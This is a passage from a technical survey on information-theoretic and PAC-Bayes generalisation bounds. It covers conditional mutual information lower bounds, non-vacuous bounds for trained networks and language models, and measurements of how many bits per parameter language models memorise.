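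They construct a problem on which every learner with excess risk at most ε has CMI of order 1/ε² or more for some distribution, provided that d is at least of order n² log n. The optimal number of training examples is also of order 1/ε², so a learner that uses its data efficiently reveals a constant fraction of the coins, and the bound √(2 · CMI/n) does not shrink as n grows.

The proof gives every candidate a score like the one above and counts the pairs in which one candidate scores high and the other low. The expected number of such pairs is a lower bound on the CMI. By the fingerprinting lemma, the training examples' scores sum to at least order ε, and a separate argument shows that their squares sum to at most order ε⁴. Both conditions can hold only if the total is spread over at least about ε²/ε⁴ = 1/ε² examples.

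A learner with more data than it needs can reduce its CMI by throwing some away. If it has 10,000 examples and trains on a random 100 of them, its CMI is at most 100 bits, which limits the gap to 0.12, but its excess risk is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01. Livni had asked whether some learner could reach the optimal rate with a CMI well below √n. The theorem of Attias and colleagues shows that none can, and it also limits what any CMI bound can prove on this problem. The guarantee cannot be smaller than either the excess risk ε or the bound on the gap, which is of order 1/(ε√n). The product of these two numbers is 1/√n, so the larger is at least of order n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples that is 0.1, ten times the optimal rate.

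When the loss is strongly convex (curved at least as much as a fixed parabola), fewer examples are enough, and the required CMI falls to order 1/ε, again of the same order as the optimal sample size. The same lower bounds hold when the CMI is measured one pair at a time. The theorem also implies that a compression scheme can learn these problems efficiently only if the number of examples it keeps grows in proportion to n, whereas a single example is enough for a threshold.

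Attias and colleagues used the proof to construct an attack. An adversary who knows the data distribution sees the model and a series of examples, some used in training and some fresh. With high probability, the adversary never mistakes a fresh example for a training example, and it identifies on the order of 1/ε² training examples.

*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) identifies the accuracy beyond which a learner must memorise training examples. In the standard setting, differentially private learners with a fixed privacy level reach an excess risk of order 1/√n + √d/n, up to logarithms, and no one can reliably identify even one of their training examples. If a learner's excess risk ε is smaller than this by a logarithmic factor, then on some problem an observer can trace on the order of 1/ε²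 of its training examples.

For example, take n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000 and drop the constants. An excess risk of 0.1 is possible with full privacy. At an excess risk of 0.05, an observer can trace about 400 examples, and at the optimal 0.01, a constant fraction of all 10,000. If d is no larger than n, privacy does not increase the achievable excess risk at this scale. The proof needs d to be only somewhat larger than n, whereas Attias and colleagues needed about n².

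For classification with a class of VC dimension d, Voitovych and colleagues show that the number of traceable examples need not exceed the order of d · log²n, a vanishing share of the training set as n grows. This result covers thresholds on the real line, which no differentially private algorithm can learn. A class can therefore be impossible to learn privately without requiring the learner to memorise its data.

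### When the labels themselves must be memorised

The convex theorems concern examples that a model reveals as a by-product of averaging. Vitaly Feldman (2020) studied a more familiar kind of memorising, in which a model gets an example's label right only because it was trained on that label. In Voitovych and colleagues' summary of the result, some classification tasks have so many rare kinds of example (a *long tail*) that an accurate learner must memorise many labels.

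A simple model shows why accurate learning can require memorisation. Suppose a fifth of all images belong to rare types, each of which makes up 1/n of the data, and the label of one type says nothing about another. In a training set of n images, about 37% of the rare types appear exactly once, and these types account for roughly 7% of new images. A learner that treats a single odd image as noise has to guess the labels of these new images, and with ten categories it would get 90% of them wrong. Memorising the label of each type seen once lowers its error on new data by more than 6 percentage points. The learner can't tell in advance which odd images are mistakes and which represent a type that will come up again.

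Gavin Brown, Mark Bun, Feldman and others (2021) measured memorisation by I(W;S). They found that on some natural prediction problems, an accurate model has to contain a constant fraction of all the bits in its training set, including bits that are irrelevant to the task. This is stronger than any result in the convex setting, where Voitovych and colleagues note that rounding the weights to a grid can keep the information far below the entropy of the training set.

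### Loss differences

These lower bounds all concern what the weights reveal, so the losses could still reveal much less, as they do for the image classifiers in the previous section. In October 2026, *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* ruled this out for a class of convex problems that includes logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the squared length of the weights. At the optimal sample size and in a dimension at least proportional to n, for every accurate learner there is a distribution on which the loss differences carry on the order of n bits about the n coins.

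The simplest case is a ridge problem with loss −⟨w, z⟩ + ½‖w‖², whose training loss is smallest at the average z̄ of the training examples. The penalty is the same for both members of a pair, so it drops out of the loss difference. What remains is the following sum:

- ±1/n, where the sign is the coin of that pair, because the training example makes up 1/n of z̄ and so lowers its own loss;
- random contributions from the other pairs, with a combined standard deviation of √(2/(nd)) when the coordinates are fair coins.

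The coin therefore contributes √(d/(2n)) standard deviations to the loss difference. For d = 2n this is one standard deviation, and the sign of the loss difference gives the correct coin in 84% of pairs. For d = 64n it is almost 6 standard deviations, and the sign is practically never wrong, so the loss differences contain nearly all n bits.

The true gap in this example is 1/n. The loss-difference bound multiplies √(2 · information/n) by the range of the losses, which does not shrink with n, although the differences are typically about 1/n. Replacing the range with the root-mean-square size of the differences gives a bound of the right order. But that size already bounds the gap without any information term, since an average cannot exceed the root of the average square.

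If the observer sees each loss difference with added normal noise of standard deviation τ, then by the theorem, the worst-case information about the coins is of order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits. Noise as large as the excess risk still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair, and noise ten times as large leaves about a hundredth. The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change the average gap, and noise on the scale of the losses' range brings the bound down to order ε. The constants in the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the result gives only orders of magnitude.

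### Measuring a projected or rounded model

The noise on the loss differences suggests a general way around the lower bounds, which is to measure the information in a simplified copy of the model that has about the same average generalisation gap. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* does this with random low-dimensional projections of the weights, and *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) combines projection with rounding for the CMI.

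The hard problem of Attias and colleagues, with loss −⟨w, z⟩, shows how much projection can achieve. Its average gap is the average of ⟨W, z̄ − μ⟩. Let θ be a list of d independent standard normal numbers, drawn without regard to the data. For any fixed a and b, the average of ⟨θ, a⟩ · ⟨θ, b⟩ over θ is ⟨a, b⟩, so

average gap = average of ⟨θ, W⟩ · ⟨θ, z̄ − μ⟩

Now replace the number ⟨θ, W⟩ with V, which is the same number plus standard normal noise. The noise averages to zero, so the equation still holds. V has an average square of at most 2, and even an observer who knows θ learns at most ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats about S from it. Applying the step from information to gap with V in place of the model gives, for large d,

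average gap ≤ √(2 · 2 · 0.35/n) ≈ 1.18/√n

For n = 100 this is 0.12 in every large dimension. When μ = 0, the weights that fit the training data best have a gap of 0.1.

This does not contradict the lower bounds, because they apply to accurate learners and the single number V is useless as a model. Livni notes that rounding the weights to a fine grid hardly changes the loss, so the rounded algorithm is still an accurate learner and the lower bound on information still applies to it. Compression helps only if it makes the model inaccurate while preserving its average generalisation gap. That is easy here because the loss is linear in the weights. For a neural network, one has to bound the error that the projection introduces. In the linear problem, the elementary argument is also simpler and gives a slightly better bound, since the gap is at most ‖z̄ − μ‖ and hence at most 1/√n on average.

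### Combining information with stability

The optimal rate for gradient descent can be proved using *stability*, meaning that replacing one training example changes the loss on any other example only a little. With n² steps of a suitable size, this bounds the generalisation gap by about 8/√n. Wang and Mao brought stability into the information-theoretic bounds in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023). Their measure resembles the CMI but conditions on models rather than examples.

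The ridge problem shows why this can help. Replacing one example moves the average z̄ by at most 2/n, so the part of any loss that matters for the gap also changes by at most 2/n. A bound scaled by this change stays of order 1/n even if the information about each example is a full bit. The per-example offsets of Peng and colleagues rely on the same closeness of neighbouring models. Such bounds are small mainly because of stability, and the information can improve them only by a limited factor when it is close to its maximum.

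Attias and colleagues object that Wang and Mao's measure is unsuitable for studying memorisation because it conditions on something else. It can be small even when an algorithm's output identifies every training example. This is an advantage for someone who only wants to bound the generalisation gap.

### Worst-case distributions

The hard distributions need not resemble real data. In the convex constructions, every coordinate is an independent coin flip, there are more coordinates than examples, and no direction matters more than another. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels are usually similar and much of the variation lies in relatively few directions.

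The noisy average shows how much this could matter. With n = 100 and d = 10¹⁰ independent coordinates, noise that doubled the excess risk left about 3.5 billion nats of mutual information. Suppose instead that the examples still have length 1 but vary in only 10 directions, which the algorithm does not know. The same noise, spread over all 10¹⁰ coordinates, is now tiny compared with the sampling error in those 10 directions. But only those directions carry information, so the total is about (10/2) · ln(1 + 10¹⁰/10) ≈ 104 nats.

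The convex lower bounds hold for a typical distribution in the family they use, not only for an unusual one chosen for each learner. The fingerprinting lemma averages over randomly drawn biases, and the loss-difference theorem holds on average over a distribution of biases fixed before the learner is chosen. The threshold theorem is weaker in this respect because its proof builds the data distribution from a table of the learner's own outputs.

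## Bounds computed for trained neural networks and language models

To bound the error of one trained network on real data, an analyst can pick a concrete reference distribution Q and calculate the divergence from it. The PAC-Bayes bound allows this because it holds for every distribution over models at once, even one that the analyst chooses after training. The unknown P(W|S) can therefore give way to a simple distribution P near the trained network. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − β over the training set,

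kl( training loss of P, loss of P on new data ) ≤ [ D(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/β) ] / n

where kl is the binary KL divergence. The guarantee covers P. It covers the network that an engineer deploys only if P puts all its probability on that network, and many published bounds instead cover a noisy or compressed copy.

### Gaussian noise around the weights

Suppose P adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each trained weight, and Q adds the same noise to the starting weights. The divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2s². If training moved the weights a distance of 5 and s is 0.05, the divergence is 5,000 nats. With 60,000 examples and a training error of 3% for the noisy network, the bound on its true error is about 15%. More noise lowers the divergence but raises the training error, so the analyst chooses the centre and noise of P to minimise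 the bound.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this recipe in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their bound on MNIST was about 17%, while the test error was about 2.5%, according to a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Short descriptions of the weights

P can also be a single compressed model. If Q is based on a code for models, the divergence is at most the codeword's length in bits times ln 2. With 50,000 training images, the square-root bound guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only if the codeword has at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The weights of the small Inception network take up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits each.

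Wenda Zhou and others compressed trained networks in this way in 2019. Their bound on the error was 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%. Sanae Lotfi and others (2022) trained networks only along a small number of random directions in the space of weights, so that a short list of rounded numbers describes the change from the starting weights. Göring and colleagues list the bounds of Lotfi and others as 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100.

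### References learned from part of the data

These reference distributions do not depend on the training examples. An analyst can instead centre Q on a network trained on a subset A of the data, as long as the training loss and n in the bound include only the remaining examples.

*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite and others, 2021) showed that such a reference can give a better bound than Q = P(W), and can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. The bound improves because it leaves out I(W;A), which can be most of I(W;S).

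In the extreme, this method becomes an ordinary test on held-out data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, trained a ResNet-18 on 60 or 70% of their CIFAR-10 training images. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and used the remaining images to adjust the noise's centre and size. The noisy network's test error was 11.3%, and the bound was 14.0%. The network's divergence from the reference was only 1.6 nats, whereas the term ln(2√n/β) is about 10 nats for this much data. The later training had hardly changed the network, so the bound mostly reflects how well the first network did on images it had not seen.

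### What counts as an example in text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent examples.

Lotfi and others solved the first problem by mixing the model's prediction p with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

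smoothed p = (1 − α) · p + α/V

The loss is then at most log₂(V/α). *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses the same technique with α = 0.5. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the largest possible loss is 16.6 bits per token, and even a certain and correct prediction has a loss of 1 bit. A uniform guess has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound above that value is vacuous.

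For the second problem, Lotfi and others treated a whole sequence of tokens as one example, which leaves few examples. Ten billion tokens make ten million sequences of 1,000 tokens. With a loss range of 16 bits, keeping the bound within 3 bits per token of the training loss then requires a codeword of at most about 127 kilobytes, or 0.008 bits per weight for a model with 124 million weights. To reach such sizes, they used SubLoRA, which trains low-rank changes to the weights within a random subspace. It gave a bound of about 12 bits per token for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The bound applies to the compressed model, which predicts text much worse than an ordinary one.

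A follow-up by Lotfi and others treats each token, rather than each document, as an example. At each position it compares the loss on the actual next token with the average loss over the tokens that could have followed the same context. Given the earlier text, this difference averages zero, so a concentration theorem applies even though the tokens depend on each other. Counting tokens gives a thousand times more examples, so rounding the weights to a few bits is enough for a non-vacuous bound, even for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The bounds cover new continuations of contexts in the training text, which is weaker than covering new documents.

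### Describing a training run

Marc Finzi and others sharpened the token-level bound in 2025. Let c be the length of the code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out a small term for the probability of failure, the bound is

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + c · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √c

where Σ depends on the variance of the loss. A common rule for efficient pre-training uses 20 tokens per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits then gives c = 0.14, and the terms without Σ already add 2.0 nats per token. At 1 bit per weight they add 0.64 nats.

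Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get close to 1 bit per weight by describing the training run instead of the weights. A student model generates a series of random candidate batches of text. A selection rule accepts one of them so that the accepted batch has the same distribution as a sample from a teacher model, which trains on real data. The student trains on the accepted batch, and the code records only that batch's position in the series. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and random seed can repeat the run from these records.

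Each step lengthens the code by roughly the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, so a batch adds little once the two models make similar predictions. The code length therefore does not automatically grow with the number of weights. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. With 20 tokens per weight, their bound was tighter than the one for 4-bit weights, even assuming that rounding does not worsen the model, and it tightened as the models grew. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, as expected from gradual overfitting.

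The bound applies to the student, but Qiu and colleagues compare it with the test loss of ordinary models. They calculate the code length without producing the code, because encoding time can grow exponentially with the KL divergence of each step.

### Prompts and small adaptors

Describing the changes to an existing model takes far fewer bits than describing a new one. The reference distribution Q can include the pre-trained model, so only the change has to be encoded. The guarantee fails if the pre-training text contained the examples used to compute the bound, because Q then depends on them.

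*Prompt optimisation* changes only the instruction that the model receives. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, take Q to be a language model's distribution over texts, so the divergence for a single prompt is −ln of its probability under Q. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on hate speech detection with 150 to 300 labelled examples, and conditioned Q on a sentence explaining that a prompt for this task would follow. A search that minimised the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a divergence of 17.4 nats. Its training error was 13.1%, its test error 11.2% and its reported bound 46.8% at 90% confidence. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, with a divergence of 83.3 nats. This prompt had a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%), although the confidence intervals overlap.

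The reported bounds match the paper's formula only if one halves its last term. With the full term, the best bound would be 61%, which is worse than a coin flip. The binary KL bound gives 37% from the same figures, which is a non-vacuous guarantee for the original model with the chosen prompt. A reference distribution learned from earlier prompts gave a looser bound, which is valid only if the search for those prompts used other examples.

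*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained a teacher with a large adaptor, a set of added weights that modifies a frozen model. They then trained a student with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network to imitate the teacher, and rounded these 3,984 numbers to five levels.

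The model's answers are random, which adds a second source of chance. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind each answer as part of the example, so each student always gives the same answer to the same problem and random numbers. They measured accuracy on 4,096 training problems with 64 answers each. The last column of the table gives the number of percentage points to subtract from the student's measured accuracy, calculated with their formula at 95% confidence.

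| Domain | Training problems | Code length, bits | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.4 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies exceeded the accuracy of the untrained base model by 9 to 51 points. They apply to the compressed student, which kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The divergence from Q must be small for the bound to be useful. A student with a standard adaptor has too long a code, so its bound was vacuous at every level of rounding.

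Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compress even further. They adapt judges, which are models that check whether another model's output is safe. For one 32-layer judge, they train a single number per layer and round it to 2 bits, which takes 64 bits. They use one 16-bit scale for the whole network, because a separate scale for each layer would take 512 bits, and this brings the total to 80 bits. With the overhead for marking where the code ends, the divergence is at most 63 nats. The guarantee covers the rounded judge, which is also the model they propose to deploy.

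Among the judges tested, the size of the adaptor affected the bound more than the size of the base model did. This is partly because the method adds nothing to the code length for the base model. The bounds show that the adaptation generalises, but not why the base model, with its billions of weights, is good at the task.

### Guarantees for the original network

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a simple *surrogate* to the network of interest. The original network can be wrong on an example only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

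error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement needs fresh examples but no labels. The table gives their bounds in per cent, at 99% confidence, for several kinds of surrogate.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed network | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Network with Gaussian noise | 4.83 | 28.13 |
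| Network trained on a few selected examples | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| *Test error of the original network* | *0.50* | *5.84* |

The bounds for the compressed and noisy surrogates use a KL divergence to Q. The tightest bound has no KL term because it comes from testing the surrogate on training images that the random selection left out.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified language models that classify product reviews, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010. Each surrogate had a code of about 2 kilobytes.

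Göring and colleagues do not use a code or a divergence from Q at all. They take the numbers in the network's last hidden layer as a description of each image, and classify a new image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. The error of the original network is then at most the sum of three rates:

- the error of the nearest-neighbour rule on held-out images;
- how often this rule disagrees with a network trained without those images;
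- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on everything.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for chance raise the total to a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They fix both networks, find which features occur in a calibration text, and bound the loss by counting the possible subsets of features. Counting subsets corresponds to using a uniform reference distribution over them, and the bound contains no divergence between distributions of weights. A further term for the autoencoder's error extends the guarantee to the original model.

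With 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 bits of a uniform guess. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for a uniform guess. With a smaller calibration text, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the value for a uniform guess.

Most of the looseness in the GPT-2 bound comes from an approximation. The calibration text activated 24,399 of 24,576 features, and the paper's formula gives about 24,600 nats for the choice of those features. Choosing them is equivalent to choosing which 177 to leave out, and an exact count of the possible choices gives about 1,050 nats. With this number the bound falls to about 9.3 bits, compared with a measured loss of 7.4 bits for the model rebuilt from the selected features.

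### Comparison with a held-out test set

An engineer can also bound the error by counting mistakes on labelled examples held out from training. The model does not depend on these examples, so this bound needs no code and no Q. The table compares the guarantees above with those a labelled test set of the given size would give at the same confidence, if its error equalled the measured one.

| Model | Measured error | Published bound | Bound from a test set |
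|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with the best-bounded prompt | 11.2% | 46.8% | 15%, with 160 examples |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, by surrogate | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.5%, with 9,000 images |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, by nearest neighbours | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.7%, with 10,000 images |

The ResNet-18 comparison needs no extra images, because Bazinet and colleagues had already kept about 9,000 images out of training to measure disagreement. CIFAR-10 provides the labels for those images.

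For the reinforcement learning experiments, Zhu and colleagues prove that the formula does not depend on the code length if the problems are fresh. With 4,096 fresh problems, fewer than 1% of the mathematics set, the amount to subtract falls from 10.9 points to 2.4. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also concede that a standard bound on the loss of the fixed language model would be tighter than theirs. For GPT-2, it would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss.

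Lamb and colleagues defend bounds that use the training data because labelled safety data can be scarce, and these bounds allow every example to be used for training. This argument is weaker for very small adaptors. With 1,000 labelled examples and a judge error rate of 5%, the bound from the training data is about 17% for the 80-bit adaptor. Setting aside 200 examples for testing gives a bound of about 8%, and an adaptor with 32 adjustable numbers probably loses little from training on the other 800.

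The better argument for computing a bound is that a test set measures an error rate without explaining it. Lamb and colleagues make this argument, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use it to justify their looser bound. Qiu and colleagues provide the clearest example. A test set can show that a larger model does better, but not that it also has a shorter description at the same loss.

Göring and colleagues trained networks with an added penalty that pushes images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% of random guessing as the nearest-neighbour error rose. This is evidence that the arrangement of classes in the hidden layers affects generalisation, although the penalty may also have changed the networks in other ways.

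### Whether a bound tracks generalisation

To explain why some networks generalise better than others, a bound should be lower for the better ones, but a non-vacuous bound need not be. Bazinet and colleagues calculated an earlier bound, based on dividing the input space into regions, for their networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound was 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed by a factor of almost twelve.

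Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures calculated from trained networks are *fragile*. Small changes to training that hardly affect the network's performance, such as a different learning rate or another variant of SGD, can change a measure's value or even reverse its trend as the training set grows. They single out the *path norm*, which is based on the sizes of the weights along the paths through the network.

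One reason is that different weights can define the same function. In many networks, each hidden unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a layer of such units and halving all the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. If the two sets of weights each had a squared length of 100, their total squared length rises from 200 to 425, and the divergence from a Gaussian reference centred on zero also more than doubles.

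Zhang and Louis find that the PAC-Bayes measure with this reference is less sensitive to training settings than many other measures, but that it does not reflect at all how the difficulty of the data affects the error as the training set grows. A PAC-Bayes bound that places its reference on functions instead of weights does reflect this. It uses the probability that a randomly chosen network fits all the training labels, which is larger when the labels follow a simple pattern. This bound depends only on the data and the architecture, so it cannot explain differences in error between two networks that share both.

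*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Michael Gastpar and others, proves more generally that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound that uses only the training set and the learned model can be *uniformly tight*. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true loss for every algorithm and every data distribution.

A model that labels every training example correctly in a two-class problem may be the true rule, with an error of zero. The true rule may also agree with the model on the training set and be random everywhere else, in which case the model's error on new examples is about one half. The training set and the model are identical in both cases, so the bound is too. A bound below one half is therefore wrong when the labels are random, and a bound of one half or more is very loose when the model is the true rule.

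Some bounds also use knowledge of the algorithm, such as those based on stability. For these, the paper proves that no bound can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting for an algorithm that is accurate on certain distributions. A follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, shows that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss is stable enough.

PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid under these theorems, but they can be tight only for models to which Q assigns enough probability. Choosing Q therefore means assuming something about which models will turn out to be right. A held-out test set requires no such assumption because it provides evidence beyond the training set and the model.

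## How much language models retain of their training data

Most of the bounds for language models above cover a compressed copy or a small change to an existing model. For the full weights of a large model trained from scratch, I(W;S) limits how tight the bound can be, because no reference chosen without the training text can have a smaller average divergence. Nobody can measure I(W;S) for such a model, but the size of the stored weights is an upper bound on it, and the amount that the model demonstrably memorises is a lower bound.

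### Why samples cannot settle it

A sample of the pair (S, W) is one training set together with the model trained on it. A company that trains a large model has a single sample, and even thousands would not be enough. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and reports a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct with probability 99%, whatever the distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the reported number is almost always at most

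2 ln N + 5 nats

With 1,000 training runs this ceiling is about 19 nats. Certifying 1,000 nats would take more than e^497 runs.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. It replaces the many unlikely outcomes of any distribution with equally likely ones, so that the total number of outcomes is a constant times N². The new distribution's entropy is then at most 2 ln N plus a constant. In N draws, probably none of the unlikely outcomes appears twice, so samples from the two distributions are hard to tell apart. A method that gives a valid lower bound for every distribution therefore has to report a value that is also valid for the low-entropy one.

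Rare events that never appear in the sample can dominate the average of e^f in the Donsker–Varadhan formula. McAllester and Stratos tested an estimator based on this formula and five related ones on normal variables whose mutual information is 106 nats, with 128 samples per training step. The estimates ranged from 5 to 62 nats, even after tuning against the true value. A different estimator, which fits one model to the entropy and another to the conditional entropy and subtracts the results, gave 104 nats. However, its estimates can be too high or too low, because it takes the difference between two upper bounds.

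The ceiling applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. If we know the entropy of the training set exactly, we only have to estimate the uncertainty about the training set that remains once we know the model. Overestimating that uncertainty makes the mutual information estimate too low, so it is still a valid lower bound.

### Memorising random strings

Morris and colleagues (2025), whose paper later appeared as *How much can language models memorize?*, used random data for this purpose. They first split what a model knows about its training data into two parts. *Generalisation* is information about the process that generated the data, and *unintended memorisation* is information about the particular dataset. A model that has learned English grammar has generalised, and one that can recite a stranger's phone number has memorised. If the process itself is unknown, the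 chain rule gives

total information = I(W; process) + I(W;S | process)

Generalisation bounds hold for one fixed data distribution, so the I(W;S) in them is the second term, memorisation.

If every token is chosen uniformly at random, there is nothing to learn about the process that generates them, and all the information in the model is memorised. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a model with no information about a string needs 704 bits to encode it. After training, the model gives its training strings a higher probability and needs fewer bits to encode them, and the reduction counts as memorised information.

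This is the lower bound on mutual information from the section on the golden formula, in which one guesses the training set from the model. The model's own probabilities serve as the guess, so the total saving, averaged over training runs, cannot exceed I(W;S). (Both studies count a string with a negative saving as zero, which can inflate the average total by at most one bit per string.)

Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of random strings until the total saving levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 20 million parameters can hold about 9 megabytes, or some 100,000 strings of 704 bits. The study covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity measurements come from small ones, with 100,000 to 20 million.

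Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the amount that models stored by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

For 16-bit weights and random strings, I(W;S) therefore lies between 3.51 and 16 bits per parameter. If the starting weights and the batch order are fixed, the true value could be near 16 bits. As with the extra decimals of the rounded average, the last digits of the weights then count as information about S even if they don't affect any prediction.

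On ordinary text, memorisation also grew with the size of the dataset until the models' capacity was full, then fell as the models began to generalise.

### Whether 3.6 bits is the right number

Tan and colleagues obtained nearly the same figure by training all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The saving on 1,024 strings outside the training set was practically zero. The amount stored was still rising by a few per cent with each doubling of training time, so these figures are lower bounds on what the network can hold.

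Other experiments give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on invented biographies when each biography appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits for a time-series model and 1.0 for an image classifier. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits for two-layer versions of the transformer, the usual architecture of language models, trained to reproduce random labels. The figure evidently depends on the data, the architecture and the length of training.

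In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the earlier work more directly, arguing that previous experiments trained for too short a time and tuned too few settings. For each of 11 sets of random facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them, training for up to 40,000 passes over the data. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity appeared to grow exponentially with width.

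The result is less striking when every parameter is counted. The largest set has 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The attention and feed-forward layers of the network that learned them have 4,617 parameters, so each would have to hold about 150 bits, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. The table grows with the number of facts and makes up 99% of this network. With the table included, the six largest sets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure was levelling off. Better training therefore did not raise the amount per parameter above what Morris and colleagues found.

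### How much of the capacity models use

Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. With the prime 113, the training labels amount to about 43,000 bits, which would fit into 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Models with more capacity than their data required could still learn the rule without memorising the examples first. Memorisation came first only in even larger models, roughly at the size where fitting random labels became faster than learning the rule.

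Tan and colleagues found an even larger difference between capacity and use when they trained an adaptor with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold more than 4 million bits. Supervised training, which shows the model the right answers, stored about 193 bits specific to the training problems, or 0.1 bits per answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, reached the same accuracy and stored about 57 bits. The 193 and 57 bits come from the difference between the losses on training answers and on unseen ones, so they are the generalisation gap measured in bits. They exclude any information in the weights that doesn't affect the answers.

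How much a model retains also depends on the data. When Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in the training set of another task, a model given supervised training stored 92% of the codes' bits. A model trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because it rarely produced the right code by chance and so was almost never rewarded for it.

For models trained on web text, the best evidence comes from *membership inference*, which tries to tell whether a given document was in the training set. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of documents, much as hidden coin flips select the training data in conditional mutual information. To attack a model, they compared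 its loss on a document with the losses of 128 other models, some of which had trained on that document.

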